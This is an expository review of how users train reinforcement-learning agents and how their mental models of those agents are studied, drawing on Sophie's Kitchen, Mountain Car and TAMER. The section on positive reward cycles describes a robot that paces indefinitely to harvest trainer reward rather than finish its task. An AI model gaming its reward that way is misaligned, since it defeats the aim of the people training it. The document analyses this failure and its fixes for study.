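# Users as Trainers of Machine-Learning Agents, and What Training Teaches Them About the Agent

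## How a user can take part in training, and how understanding is measured

Most machine-learning systems learn from data that their developers collect before anyone uses them, but some keep learning from their users. A music recommender adjusts its choices when a listener marks songs as good or bad, and a household robot learns where the cups go when its owner shows it. Researchers call this interactive machine learning, or interactive reinforcement learning when the system learns from rewards. Its usual purpose is to fit a system to one person's wishes or to make it learn faster. Users who train a system may also come to understand it better than people who only watch it or read about it, because they see how it behaves and responds to their input. This needs to be tested empirically, which is difficult because people can train a system successfully without understanding it.

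### A robot, a rug and a reward

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions or outputs and can change how it chooses through training. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, study how a robot can learn from different kinds of human behaviour. Their running example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. A simplified version of that room is a three-by-three grid. The robot starts in the middle of the left-hand column, the goal is in the middle of the right-hand column, and the rug covers the square between them. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right.

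The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The room is so small that the whole policy fits on paper as one arrow per square. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, and training pushes the policy towards actions that bring a higher total. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) covers work from 2010 to 2019 in robotics, game AI and human-computer interaction. It gives the simplest reward for such a grid as −1 for every time step and +1 for reaching the goal. The route over the rug takes two steps and totals −1, while the detour along the top of the room takes four steps and totals −3. So an agent that maximises this reward walks over the rug, although its owner would prefer it to avoid the rug.

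The agent has to discover these totals by trying things. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the reward it will collect in all if it takes action $a$ in square $s$ and carries on from there. One common rule, SARSA, adjusts the estimate after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next square and action, $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count (the totals above omit this discount). The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one.

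A person is a *trainer* when they respond to what the agent does and the algorithm uses that response in its updates. The repeated cycle of action, response and update is the *training loop*. Much of this loop is invisible, because the estimates change after every move but the agent's behaviour changes only when the estimate for one action overtakes the estimate for another.

### Six things a trainer can do

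*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted human input along nine dimensions. The first is intent, since a person may mean to evaluate the agent, instruct it or describe something about the task. Input can also be unintentional, as when a camera picks up a grimace.

*Evaluative feedback* rates an action that the agent has already taken. Suppose the owner presses a minus button, worth −1, whenever the robot steps on the rug. Under reward shaping, the algorithm adds the press to the reward that the room already supplies. The short route then totals −2, which still beats −3, so the robot keeps crossing the rug however long the owner keeps pressing. It would change route only if the penalty were more than 2. Policy shaping treats the same press as evidence that "right" is the wrong arrow for the starting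 square, and a few presses may be enough to change the arrow. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they had expected of it, so their learner takes a minus to mean that the expected route was better than the one the robot took. The owner cannot tell from the button which of these algorithms is in use. People also respond late, so the robot may have left the rug by the time the owner presses, and the penalty may fall on a harmless move.

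A *preference* is a relative evaluation: the owner sees two routes and picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how the person would score the agent's behaviour, so that preferred routes tend to score higher. In the grid used by Jeon and colleagues, the unknown reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. If the owner prefers a route around the rug to one over it, that choice rules out the half of the possible rewards that favour walking on the rug. It gives no information about the goal's weight, because both routes end at the goal.

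A user gives *guidance* by indicating what the agent should do next. If the owner calls "up" while the robot is still in the starting square, the robot moves up and the algorithm learns from the result as usual. If the owner points at the top row instead, the algorithm favours moves that lead there, which requires a model of where each move leads. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call the first kind action advice and only the second guidance, which they judge the most effective kind of input for performance and user experience. Their assessment does not cover what the users understood.

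In a *demonstration*, the owner steers the robot round the rug. The learner then either copies the moves or uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats every other. In the rug grid, a single demonstration lets this second method rule out rewards that make the rug attractive, rewards that make dirt attractive, and rewards that make the goal unattractive, since the owner could have stopped short of the goal and did not. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the assumption behind this method, which is that demonstrations are optimal by the person's own internal standard. If the owner takes a scenic route, the learner therefore infers that the scenic route is the best one.

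A *correction* starts from something the agent did. The owner lets the robot set off and pushes it sideways as it nears the rug. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour. For a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues describe a way to spread one push over a whole movement by keeping the start and end fixed and bending the path smoothly through the point to which the person pushed the arm. As with the preference, the end is fixed, so the learner finds out nothing about the goal.

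The last kind is the *direct edit*, in which the owner changes the policy by hand, say by turning the arrow in the starting square from "right" to "up". The nearest category in the scheme of Metz and colleagues is descriptive feedback, which includes rules and constraints. A direct edit seems very transparent because it leaves the algorithm nothing to infer, but the owner has to know how the changed arrow will work with the rest of the policy. In the top-left square, for example, the learned arrow may well point down, because under the original reward the goal is three steps away whether the robot goes along the top or back down through the start and over the rug. If it does, the edited robot moves back and forth between the two squares and never reaches the goal.

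The robot's owner trains it for their own use. They see its next trip across the room after each response, they choose when to respond, and their own rug stays dirty if they train it badly. A paid rater who compares two outputs of a language model for a developer also gives preferences, but the developer's system picks the outputs, and the resulting model goes to other people. Metz and colleagues call uninvited input proactive and requested input reactive, and they give labelling by crowd workers as an example of reactive input. A rater who never uses the updated model doesn't see how their answers changed it, so evidence about raters is a poor guide to what users learn by training.

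### What there is to understand

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to explain and predict what it does. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) calls a mental model good if it lets a person understand the system's behaviour and very good if it lets them forecast it. A *functional* mental model covers how to use the system, such as pressing minus when the robot misbehaves. A *structural* one covers how and why the system works, for example that the press subtracts one from a total, which must fall below the detour's total before anything changes. *Soundness* is the accuracy of a mental model, however little of the system it covers. Anderson and colleagues apply the word to explanations, to mean how truthfully each part describes the system, and pair it with completeness, which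 is how much of the system the explanation covers.

A user's mental model can be of the task, the agent's current policy, or how the agent learns. In the little room, knowing the task means knowing where the goal is and that the rug is off limits. Knowing the policy means knowing what this robot would do today from the top-left square, and knowing how the agent learns means knowing what one more press would change. A user can easily understand one of these without understanding the others. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (Beierling, Richter and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people knew the task but were wrong about how the robot learns. They taught it by demonstration and added extra movements to help it follow, particularly where the robot had features such as eyes. The robot may then learn the additions as part of the movement.

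A trainer is especially likely to confuse what they want the robot to do with what it has learned to do, because they set the task. An owner asked to predict the robot's behavior can simply describe what they want, and will be right if training went well. A test therefore needs situations where the two differ. Suppose a robot has learned to detour around a rug along the top row, and the rug is then moved into that row. An owner who predicts from their wishes will expect the robot to find another way round. If the algorithm stores one estimate per square and does not represent the rug, the robot will follow its usual detour straight across it.

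### Ways of measuring it

Studies of interactive training report at least six different things that can pass for understanding.

| Measure | What the owner of the robot would face | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | "From this square, which way will it go?" | Knowledge of the current policy in the situations tested | Whether the person knows why, or predicted from common sense |
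| Comprehension question | "Why does it still cross the rug after you press minus?" | Knowledge of reasons, and of how the agent learns | Whether the person can apply that knowledge to a new case |
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand the robot?" | Confidence | Whether the confidence is justified |
| Teaching success | A count of trips that avoid the rug | That this input worked with this algorithm | Whether the trainer knew what they were doing |
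| Trust | "Would you leave it alone with the rug?" | Willingness to rely on the agent | Whether knowledge or hope lies behind it |
| Perceived accuracy | "On how many trips in ten does it keep off the rug?" | With the true count beside it, a sense of the failure rate | Where the failures occur, and why |

Only the first two test a mental model against the system itself. Perceived accuracy comes close because it can be checked, but it is a single number. An owner may know that the robot fails twice in ten trips without knowing which trips those are.

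Teaching success is the most tempting substitute for a measure of understanding, because experiments record it anyway and it is probably related to understanding. *Tell me more?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of a music recommender, found that the participants whose mental models improved most were more likely to get a recommender that satisfied them. But some algorithms can turn muddled input into good behaviour, so a user can succeed without understanding the agent. Understanding also doesn't guarantee success, since the owner with the −1 button could understand the robot completely and still be unable to keep it off the rug.

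Arzate Cruz and Igarashi observe that most studies of interactive reinforcement learning aim to improve the algorithm, and few evaluate the person's experience. Some of the algorithms they survey were tested only with a simulated trainer, a program that supplies the feedback in place of a person. Such experiments can measure how fast an agent learns, but not whether training it improves a person's understanding. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also warn against generalising from grid environments, because reward shaping works well there for all sorts of users but proved hard even for experts when the agent had to play a clone of *Super Mario Bros*.

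### A prediction test at work

Anderson and colleagues gave the same people a prediction test and a comprehension question, and the two measures produced different results. The 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, watched an agent but did not train it. The agent had already learned a simple strategy game over 30,000 rounds with the SARSA rule. It controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, it attacked one object, gaining points for damage to enemies and losing points for damage to friends or itself.

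The participants were split into four groups. The first saw only the game and the agent's moves. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's estimates. The software makes these maps by altering one object at a time, for example its size or health, and recording how much the estimate changes. The third group saw reward bars instead, which split the estimate for each possible action into six types of expected gain or loss. The fourth saw both. At every decision point, participants looked at the game map, clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. They saw the agent's move and any explanation their group received only after predicting. Each prediction was therefore about a new situation, and explanations could help only through what participants had learned from earlier ones. At the end, participants described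 how the agent worked in their own words. The researchers scored these descriptions against four concepts, including that the agent maximises its score and that it prefers attacking enemies to attacking friends.

On the descriptions, the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one explanation did not. The groups did not rank this way on the predictions. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decision points, the group with both explanations did worst of the four and the group with none did best. Anderson and colleagues attributed this to overload. The full display held 24 bars with five saliency maps for each, and participants had eight minutes per decision. At the sixth point, one participant with explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health, then friend against enemy, then the enemies' health, and picked the wrong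 target. A participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

Overload is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on descriptions. With about thirty people in each group and fourteen points to compare, some differences will arise by chance. The group with both explanations also had up to four times as many rows of saliency maps as the group with saliency maps alone, so the combination was not the only difference between them. Every group, including the one with no explanation, did best at several points. The study does establish that describing an agent well and predicting its next move well are separate achievements.

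The study also shows that results depend heavily on which situations a test includes. At the fifth decision point, there was only one enemy on the map and nearly everyone predicted the agent's move correctly, so that point can't be used to judge anyone's mental model. At the fourth, 77% predicted incorrectly. They expected the agent to deal with an enemy tank that threatened a friend, as a sensible player would, but this agent ignored tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. Most of the 19 people who predicted that move correctly had seen reward bars. No group improved visibly over the 14 rounds, but the decision points varied so much in difficulty that a modest improvement would have been hard to see.

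The descriptions showed that eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed needless penalties in the agent's estimates. A count of correct clicks would have missed this. The estimates included heavy penalties for hurting friends, even for actions that attacked enemies, because the agent's random exploratory moves had sometimes hit a friend during training.

### Three comparisons

Even if some of those participants had trained the tank themselves, a high score would not have shown that training was the reason without something to compare it with.

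The easiest comparison to run is between the same person before and after training an agent. Beierling and colleagues planned to ask users how they think a robot learns, let them train one, then go through a video of the session with them and record where their ideas changed. This design suits questions about how the agent learns, since the algorithm stays the same throughout. It suits prediction tests less well, because training changes the agent's policy. The untrained agent may move almost at random, so a higher score after training can mean merely that the agent has become predictable. The design also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of exposure, since users might have learned as much from watching the robot for half an hour.

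To isolate the effect of giving input, an experimenter can pair each trainer with a *yoked observer*, who watches the same training sessions but gives no input. Both then take the test on that agent. The observer should see the trainer's button presses, because otherwise the robot's behavior seems to change for no reason, and the trainer does better just from having more information. The observer should also know the trainer's aims, including the one about the rug, or the test should use cases like the moved rug, where knowing the aim doesn't help. If the trainer still does better, the advantage must come from taking part, perhaps from choosing what to try or paying closer attention.

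A designer who wants users to understand a product will care more about the third comparison, between a trainer and someone who receives an explanation and trains nothing. Training takes time, and a page of text may teach the same thing in two minutes. The result depends on the explanation used. Beierling and colleagues asked more than 60 experts on one robot-learning algorithm to explain it to lay users and got nine usable answers, nearly all of which contained concepts that lay readers did not know. Showing that training works better than an explanation like that would prove little. A fair test would use an explanation that lay readers have already shown they can follow, and would give equal time to reading and training.

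## Giving rewards to a simulated cook in Sophie's Kitchen

One of the first studies of how people train a reinforcement learner included none of these comparisons, although a lot of later work builds on it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in the computer game *Sophie's Kitchen*, to bake a cake. The players could only send it rewards. Earlier systems had treated a reward from a person like any other reward, but the researchers doubted that people use rewards in the way the designers of those systems assumed.

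### The kitchen and its learning rule

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, and can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one way to do this in 28 actions. The objects can be arranged in many ways, so the game has roughly 10,000 states. Sophie loses one point and returns to the start after a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven. Every other step that doesn't reach the goal subtracts 0.04, so shorter recipes score better.

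The trainer sends a reward between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up for a green box or down for a red one, while Sophie keeps acting. The trainer can also click on an object first. The researchers added this option only to see what people would try to express with it. They told trainers that the click tells Sophie what the message is about, but the algorithm treated every reward alike.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, which works like SARSA except that it looks ahead to the best action available in the next state, whichever action the agent then takes. With the trainer's reward written separately, the update is:

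$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_{\text{game}} + r_{\text{trainer}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The experiment used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.75$. The pair $(s,a)$ is always the state Sophie has just left and the action it has just taken, so a reward can't apply to an action Sophie hasn't taken yet.

All the estimates start at zero. Suppose Sophie begins by picking up the spoon and putting it straight back on the shelf. The trainer wants the bowl on the table first, so they click on the bowl and send +1, meaning "take this next".

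| What Sophie does | Trainer's reward | Estimate that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the spoon | None | Pick up the spoon | −0.012 |
| Puts the spoon back | +1, with a click on the bowl | Put the spoon back | 0.288 |
| Picks up the spoon again | None | Pick up the spoon | 0.044 |

In the second row, the update is 0.3 × (−0.04 + 1 + 0) = 0.288, and all of it goes to the estimate for putting the spoon back. The estimate for picking up the bowl is still zero. If Sophie then happens to pick up the spoon again, the estimate for that action rises to 0.7 × (−0.012) + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.288), or about 0.044, because holding the spoon now leads to an action worth 0.288. Picking up the spoon now has a higher estimate than picking up any other object on the shelf. If Sophie puts it back and the trainer points at the bowl once more, the estimate for putting the spoon back rises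 to about 0.50, so the trainer's repeated hints about the bowl have taught the agent to keep picking up the spoon and putting it back.

### What the trainers did with their rewards

On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with a wide spread, so not all of them were novices. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested the agent and paid each participant between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it finished alone. Only one of the 18 participants failed to teach the task. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover 13 people.

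Many of them used rewards as in the spoon example. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object were for the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz also counts 15 trainers who gave a positive reward to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Such a reward can hardly be praise, because Sophie has not yet done anything useful with the object. In interviews, many trainers said they had meant to indicate the object Sophie should use next. Others said they had never understood what clicking on an object did, so a few of the 15 may just have been experimenting.

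Trainers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), although the reward scale was symmetrical. Sophie's improvement does not explain this, because most trainers already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing the right things. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several trainers said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, trainers may have concluded that Sophie ignored punishment, since a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward. In a later experiment, trainers who had a separate button for encouragement used the reward less for that purpose, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

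Trainers changed their habits during the session, which is the finding most relevant to mental models. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of the task and reward less. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Trainers said that at some point they had realised their rewards were helping, even when Sophie did not react at once. Many described an agent that improved in sudden jumps. A Q-learning agent does look like that from the outside, because it explores more or less at random and its learning becomes visible only after a failure sends it back to the start. Over the same period, many trainers stopped attaching rewards to objects, which they said "did not seem to be working."

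Thomaz and colleagues conclude that many participants quickly developed the right mental model of the agent. The MIT Media Lab's project page for *Sophie's Kitchen* also lists as a finding that people's reward strategy shifts as they refine their mental models. The researchers inferred the shift from counts of rewards and from informal interviews. They did not test anyone's mental model, and no participant had to predict Sophie's next move or say what one more reward would change.

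The rising number of rewards is weak evidence for it, because an agent that gets more of the recipe right gives its trainer more to praise, and a trainer who is paid by results has a reason to keep going. The rise is even slight evidence against it. A Q-learning agent benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, as the researchers acknowledge, so someone who knew this would have rewarded heavily at the beginning.

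The abandoned object clicks are better evidence. The instructions had told the trainers that clicks worked, and they could have found out otherwise only from the session. This is functional knowledge, though, because they needed to know only that the clicks were useless, not how the algorithm assigns credit. The result also doesn't show that they had to do the training themselves, since a yoked observer who saw every click and every move might have noticed the same thing.

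### A guidance button and a hesitant look

The researchers then changed the agent to support what people had been trying to do. In the new version, the left mouse button still sends a reward, and right-clicking an object marks it with a yellow square. If the trainer marks an object before Sophie acts, the algorithm tries to choose an action that involves it. In the spoon example, right-clicking the bowl would make Sophie pick it up, and the trainer's next +1 would reward that action.

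Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, report that guidance significantly improved several measures of learning in a second user study. Thomaz describes two comparisons, with measures that include failed trials and the first success. In one, an expert trained 20 agents with and without guidance, following a strict protocol meant to get the best out of each condition, which gives an idea of how much guidance could help in theory. In the other, non-experts trained Sophie with and without the guidance button, and guidance again improved learning. Both comparisons measure teaching success. The trainers with the guidance button may have understood Sophie no better than the others, since the new algorithm did more of what people already expected it to do.

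Another change was meant to help trainers understand when Sophie was uncertain, so that they would step in when help was most useful. When Sophie has several equally good actions to choose from, it looks back and forth between the objects involved before it acts, and it looks for longer when there are more options. Trainers who saw this gaze gave less guidance than those who didn't when Sophie had few options, and more when it had many, with the dividing line at about three.

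This result comes closest, among the Sophie experiments, to showing that trainers can read the agent's internal state. People may have seen hesitation and responded to it. But the agent accepts guidance only before it acts, so a longer look may also have given them more time to click. Trainers who never thought about uncertainty could then have produced much the same pattern. Asking them what a long look meant, or how many options they thought Sophie had, would have shown which explanation was right.

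The redesigned Sophie also responds to a negative reward by undoing its last action where it can, for example by putting down what it has just picked up. Thomaz reports that this improved learning too. Trainers can now see a reaction to punishment, which was missing before. The reaction might also mislead them, since it follows a fixed rule and would happen even if Sophie's estimates had barely changed.

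### Reward as a message

The trainers' behaviour in *Sophie's Kitchen* fits a more general account of what people mean by a reward, set out by Ho and colleagues in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work as showing that teachers are strongly inclined to use rewards to signal what they want. They seem to work out what policy the agent is following, compare it with the policy they would like, and reward or punish accordingly. Such a teacher gives +1 to mean "yes, like that", but a reinforcement learner treats it as an amount it can collect more than once.

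When a trainer means rewards as messages but the agent adds them up as amounts, the result can be what researchers call a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that gives the agent a net gain in reward each time it is repeated. For example, a robot is one step short of its goal, and its trainer gives +1 for every step forward, including the last one, and −0.5 for every step back. The trainer's meaning is clear, but a step back and a step forward return the robot to the same square with a net reward of 0.5. Finishing the task gives +1 once and ends the trial. Six trips back and forth give 3, and the robot can still finish afterwards. If later rewards count as much as early ones, a robot that maximises its total reward will never finish.

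Discounting changes the result, and by more than one might expect. If the robot goes back and forth for ever, the value $L$ of doing so from the square next to the goal satisfies

$$L = -0.5 + \gamma\,(1 + \gamma L), \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.75, as in *Sophie's Kitchen*, the loop is worth about 0.57 and finishing is worth 1, so the robot finishes. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loop is worth about 2.1, so the robot paces indefinitely. The behavior changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.82. Two trainers could therefore give identical rewards and get opposite results because of a setting neither can see.

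A trainer who knows why the robot paces can easily fix the problem by deducting a full point for each step back, so that pacing is no longer worthwhile at any discount. But a trainer who thinks of rewards as messages has no reason to make the rewards and penalties balance, and one who prefers praise to punishment, as most of Sophie's trainers did, is likely to leave pacing worthwhile. The natural reaction to a pacing robot is to praise its forward steps more warmly, which increases the reward for pacing.

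A designer can also change how the agent learns. Under policy shaping, the agent doesn't try to maximize the sum of its ratings. "Forward" would always have better ratings than "back", so the robot would walk to its goal. It would also do so under TAMER, an algorithm that chooses the action it predicts the trainer would rate highest. Such changes make the agent easier to teach because it works more like people already believe it does, but it remains unclear whether teaching it corrects any of their mistaken beliefs.

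### Rating an action or naming one

Thomaz and her colleagues had added guidance to an agent that already took rewards. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) assigned the two kinds of input to separate groups. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning trained a simulated car to drive out of a valley. In this standard test problem, called Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. A good rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Every student heard a description of the solution before starting.

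Ten students gave evaluative feedback by pressing one key to approve of the car's last action, which added 1 to the reward, or another to disapprove, which subtracted 1. The other ten gave guidance, which the study calls informative advice, by pressing a key for left or right, and the car took that action. Students in both groups had half a second to respond at each step and could lengthen or shorten that time. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

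The researchers could check the students' advice because the best action in each state is known. Guidance was almost twice as accurate as evaluative feedback, and the guidance group gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). Both groups had heard the same explanation of the problem, and Bignold and colleagues think delay is a more likely cause of the difference than misunderstanding. If a student presses "yes" too late, the approval goes to whatever the car did next, and an untrained car acts largely at random. A late "left" is usually still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. Late key presses would also explain why the guidance group made most of its mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes.

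This makes it harder to infer anything from a count of rewards. A trainer may understand the task well and still give the algorithm meaningless feedback. The study also found, as *Sophie's Kitchen* had, that most ratings were positive, with 66% positive overall and at least 57% positive from each student.

Unlike Thomaz, Bignold and colleagues asked students to rate their understanding of the environment before training as well as after. Students gave the first rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, after a five-minute explanation, and the second when they had finished with the car. Both groups gave higher ratings the second time. At the start, the group that would rate actions felt more confident than the group that would name them (p = 0.054), perhaps because its job was easier to grasp. By the end, the groups did not differ (p = 0.70).

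These numbers are weak evidence about mental models of the agent, because the students were rating their own understanding of the task. The tests also compare the two groups, and the researchers report no test of whether either group's rating rose by more than chance. They set an unusual significance threshold of 0.1146 because they had so few participants, and this is also the exact p-value of the weakest self-rated difference that they call significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, none of the tested differences in self-ratings would be significant.

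That weakest result came from a question about the agent itself. Students rated how well it had followed their advice, and the guidance group rated it higher. They were right to, since the guided car always followed the advice, while a "yes" or "no" only adjusted an estimate that might not affect the car's behaviour until much later. With ten people in each group, the difference may be chance. If it is real, it shows that the students noticed how the car responded, but not necessarily that they knew why.

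### What people infer from watching a learner

All these studies rely heavily on what trainers did with their mouse or keyboard. Hilpert and colleagues wanted to ask people directly what they thought a learning robot was doing. They removed the training altogether because they thought a teacher's expectations shape the feedback, and the feedback shapes the robot, so it is hard to tell what the teacher has understood. Their participants imagined that they were teachers but could only watch.

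In the first of two studies, nine people watched videos of a Q-learning agent finding its way across a frozen lake full of holes. Five of them were students who had met reinforcement learning before. They talked aloud as they watched, answering questions about what was going on in the agent's brain and why it acted as it did. The researchers separated the transcripts into 264 statements and found four recurring themes:

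- the agent's goals (23 mentions)
- what the agent knows (36)
- how it makes decisions (50)
- how it learns (18)

Some of these inferences were wrong. For instance, observers thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but nothing in its reward concerned safety. The word "brain" and the human-looking character on the screen may well have led them to think of the agent as a person.

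The second study therefore used robots and a more neutral questionnaire. Thirty-four people recruited online watched a cleaning robot learn to collect dirt and leave a room without breaking any vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. The cleaning robot was again a Q-learning agent with a table of estimates, while the arm used a more complex algorithm suited to continuous movement. The participants first read a non-technical introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's objectives and rewards. They then saw three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and answered an open question on each theme after every clip, giving 816 responses in total.

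Observers also estimated what percentage of the task each robot had learned, and the researchers compared these estimates with the rewards the robots had actually earned. The estimates rose steadily for both robots, which alone is weak evidence of good judgment, because anyone who assumes that practice helps would give rising estimates without looking closely. However, the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm overtook it later, and the observers' average estimates switched order in the same way. So observers could tell roughly how far each robot had got without giving it any rewards. To show that training helps people judge an agent's progress, a study would have to show that trainers judge it better than these observers did.

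The observers were less reliable about how the robots learned. Much of what they wrote was roughly right, for example that the robot learned by trial and error, from feedback or by repeating what had worked. Other answers credited it with abstract reasoning. One observer thought that the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and studied them in turn, but the robot kept a separate estimate for every square and action and did not represent quadrants. Although everyone had read an introduction to reinforcement learning, the researchers found only eight cases in which someone explicitly referred to machine-learning mechanisms.

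The study sorted the answers by theme and did not mark them as true or false, so we cannot tell how common the mistakes were. Other researchers have scored the mismatch between a person's mental model and a robot's real workings, and these answers could be scored the same way. One investigator did most of the sorting, although other researchers reviewed the categories. The robots improved over time, and by the last clip people had almost stopped saying that a robot lacked knowledge or was still finding out about its surroundings. This shows that people revise their picture of a learner as they watch it, which Thomaz had inferred from trainers' rewards but had not observed directly.

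After each clip, participants in the same survey said how they would help the robot learn the task better. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, analyse the 204 answers and use them to criticise interactive studies in general. They argue that teachers in a live session see the robot make mistakes and adjust their feedback to compensate for the way it learns, and that experimenters then mistake these workarounds for the teachers' own approach. They call this the "Reactive Mask". To avoid it, the researchers asked people who could not intervene and so had nothing to compensate for.

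The answers range well beyond reward and punishment. The researchers describe them using the TOSS framework, which covers triggers (what the robot does that prompts the teacher to step in), objectives (what the teacher wants to change), signals (how they would convey it) and strategies (their overall approach). Some people would praise or correct the robot as a coach does. Others would redesign it, for example by adding a sensor, or make the task easier by removing some of the vases. Several wanted to just tell it things, and one would "provide a map with dirty area and furniture". Some would leave the robot alone to see what it could work out.

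The criticism applies to *Sophie's Kitchen*. A trainer who sends many rewards may believe that this is how Sophie learns, or may have given up on a better idea that the interface does not allow, and the log looks the same in both cases. The alternative is to ask people what they would do with an imaginary set of tools, but their answers show what they assume about a robot before they have tried to teach it. The person with the map assumed that the robot could read one, but the cleaning robot's table of estimates has no place for a map, and nothing in the survey would have revealed this. Sophie's trainers also began with a false belief, that clicking on an object told the agent something, and many stopped after trying it. *Teaching is a Process* would count that change as an adaptation to the robot that hides how people prefer to teach, but it is also one of the few things in these experiments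 that trainers demonstrably learned about the agent.

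## The TAMER agent and displays of what it has learned

Sophie learned to maximize reward, although its trainers often meant rewards as messages. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which dates from 2009, instead takes the action it predicts its trainer will like best. Later researchers used TAMER to test whether people teach an agent better when they can see how its learning is going. Others built rival algorithms based on different ideas of what people mean when they give praise, criticism, or no feedback.

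### How TAMER learns from a late key press

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, divide TAMER, which they invented, into three modules. The first accounts for the trainer's delay in responding. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot crosses a grid of 30 squares, taking one step every 0.8 seconds, and the trainer has one key for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1). The algorithm assumes that a key press refers to something that happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the trainer presses the reward key 0.3 seconds after the robot begins a step left, the window runs from 0.1 seconds before the step began to 0.15 seconds after, so 60% of the reward goes to that step and 40% to the one before it.

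The second module fits a reward model, written $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. Each action's shares of recent key presses add up to a label $h$, and the prediction moves part of the way towards it. In the simplest version, with a separate prediction for every square and action, the update is:

$$\hat{R}_H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{R}_H(s,a) + \eta\,\big(h - \hat{R}_H(s,a)\big)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.2 and the prediction starts at zero, a label of 0.6 raises it to 0.12. The third module takes the action with the highest prediction.

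Unlike Sophie's rule, this update has no term for the next state. When Sophie's trainer gave a reward as a hint about the bowl, but it was credited to putting the spoon back, the value of picking up the spoon also rose. TAMER would also credit that reward to the wrong action, but the error would affect only that action and any that the model treats as similar.

### Why TAMER ignores the future

TAMER's discount factor $\gamma$ is zero, so it considers only the reward for its immediate action. The justification is that the trainer has already considered the action's later consequences. For example, a trainer who praises the first step of a detour knows where the detour leads, so an agent that added expected future praise to that reward would count the consequences twice.

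Knox and Stone noticed that other designers had also been using lower discount factors with human rewards, without remarking on it. Programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9, but systems that learned from human rewards mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

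To test whether short-sighted agents do better, Knox and Stone first took reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER on the Mountain Car problem and let new agents maximise the predicted rewards at various discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. Because those people had trained a short-sighted agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently, Knox and Stone then had 42 people recruited online train the grid robot, each with one of five discount factors. The robot's success fell as $\gamma$ rose, and the difference between the extremes was large (p = 0.0006). The positive reward cycle seems to be the cause, since 35 of the 42 trainers gave rewards that would have let a robot with $\gamma = 1$ earn more by circling forever than by finishing.

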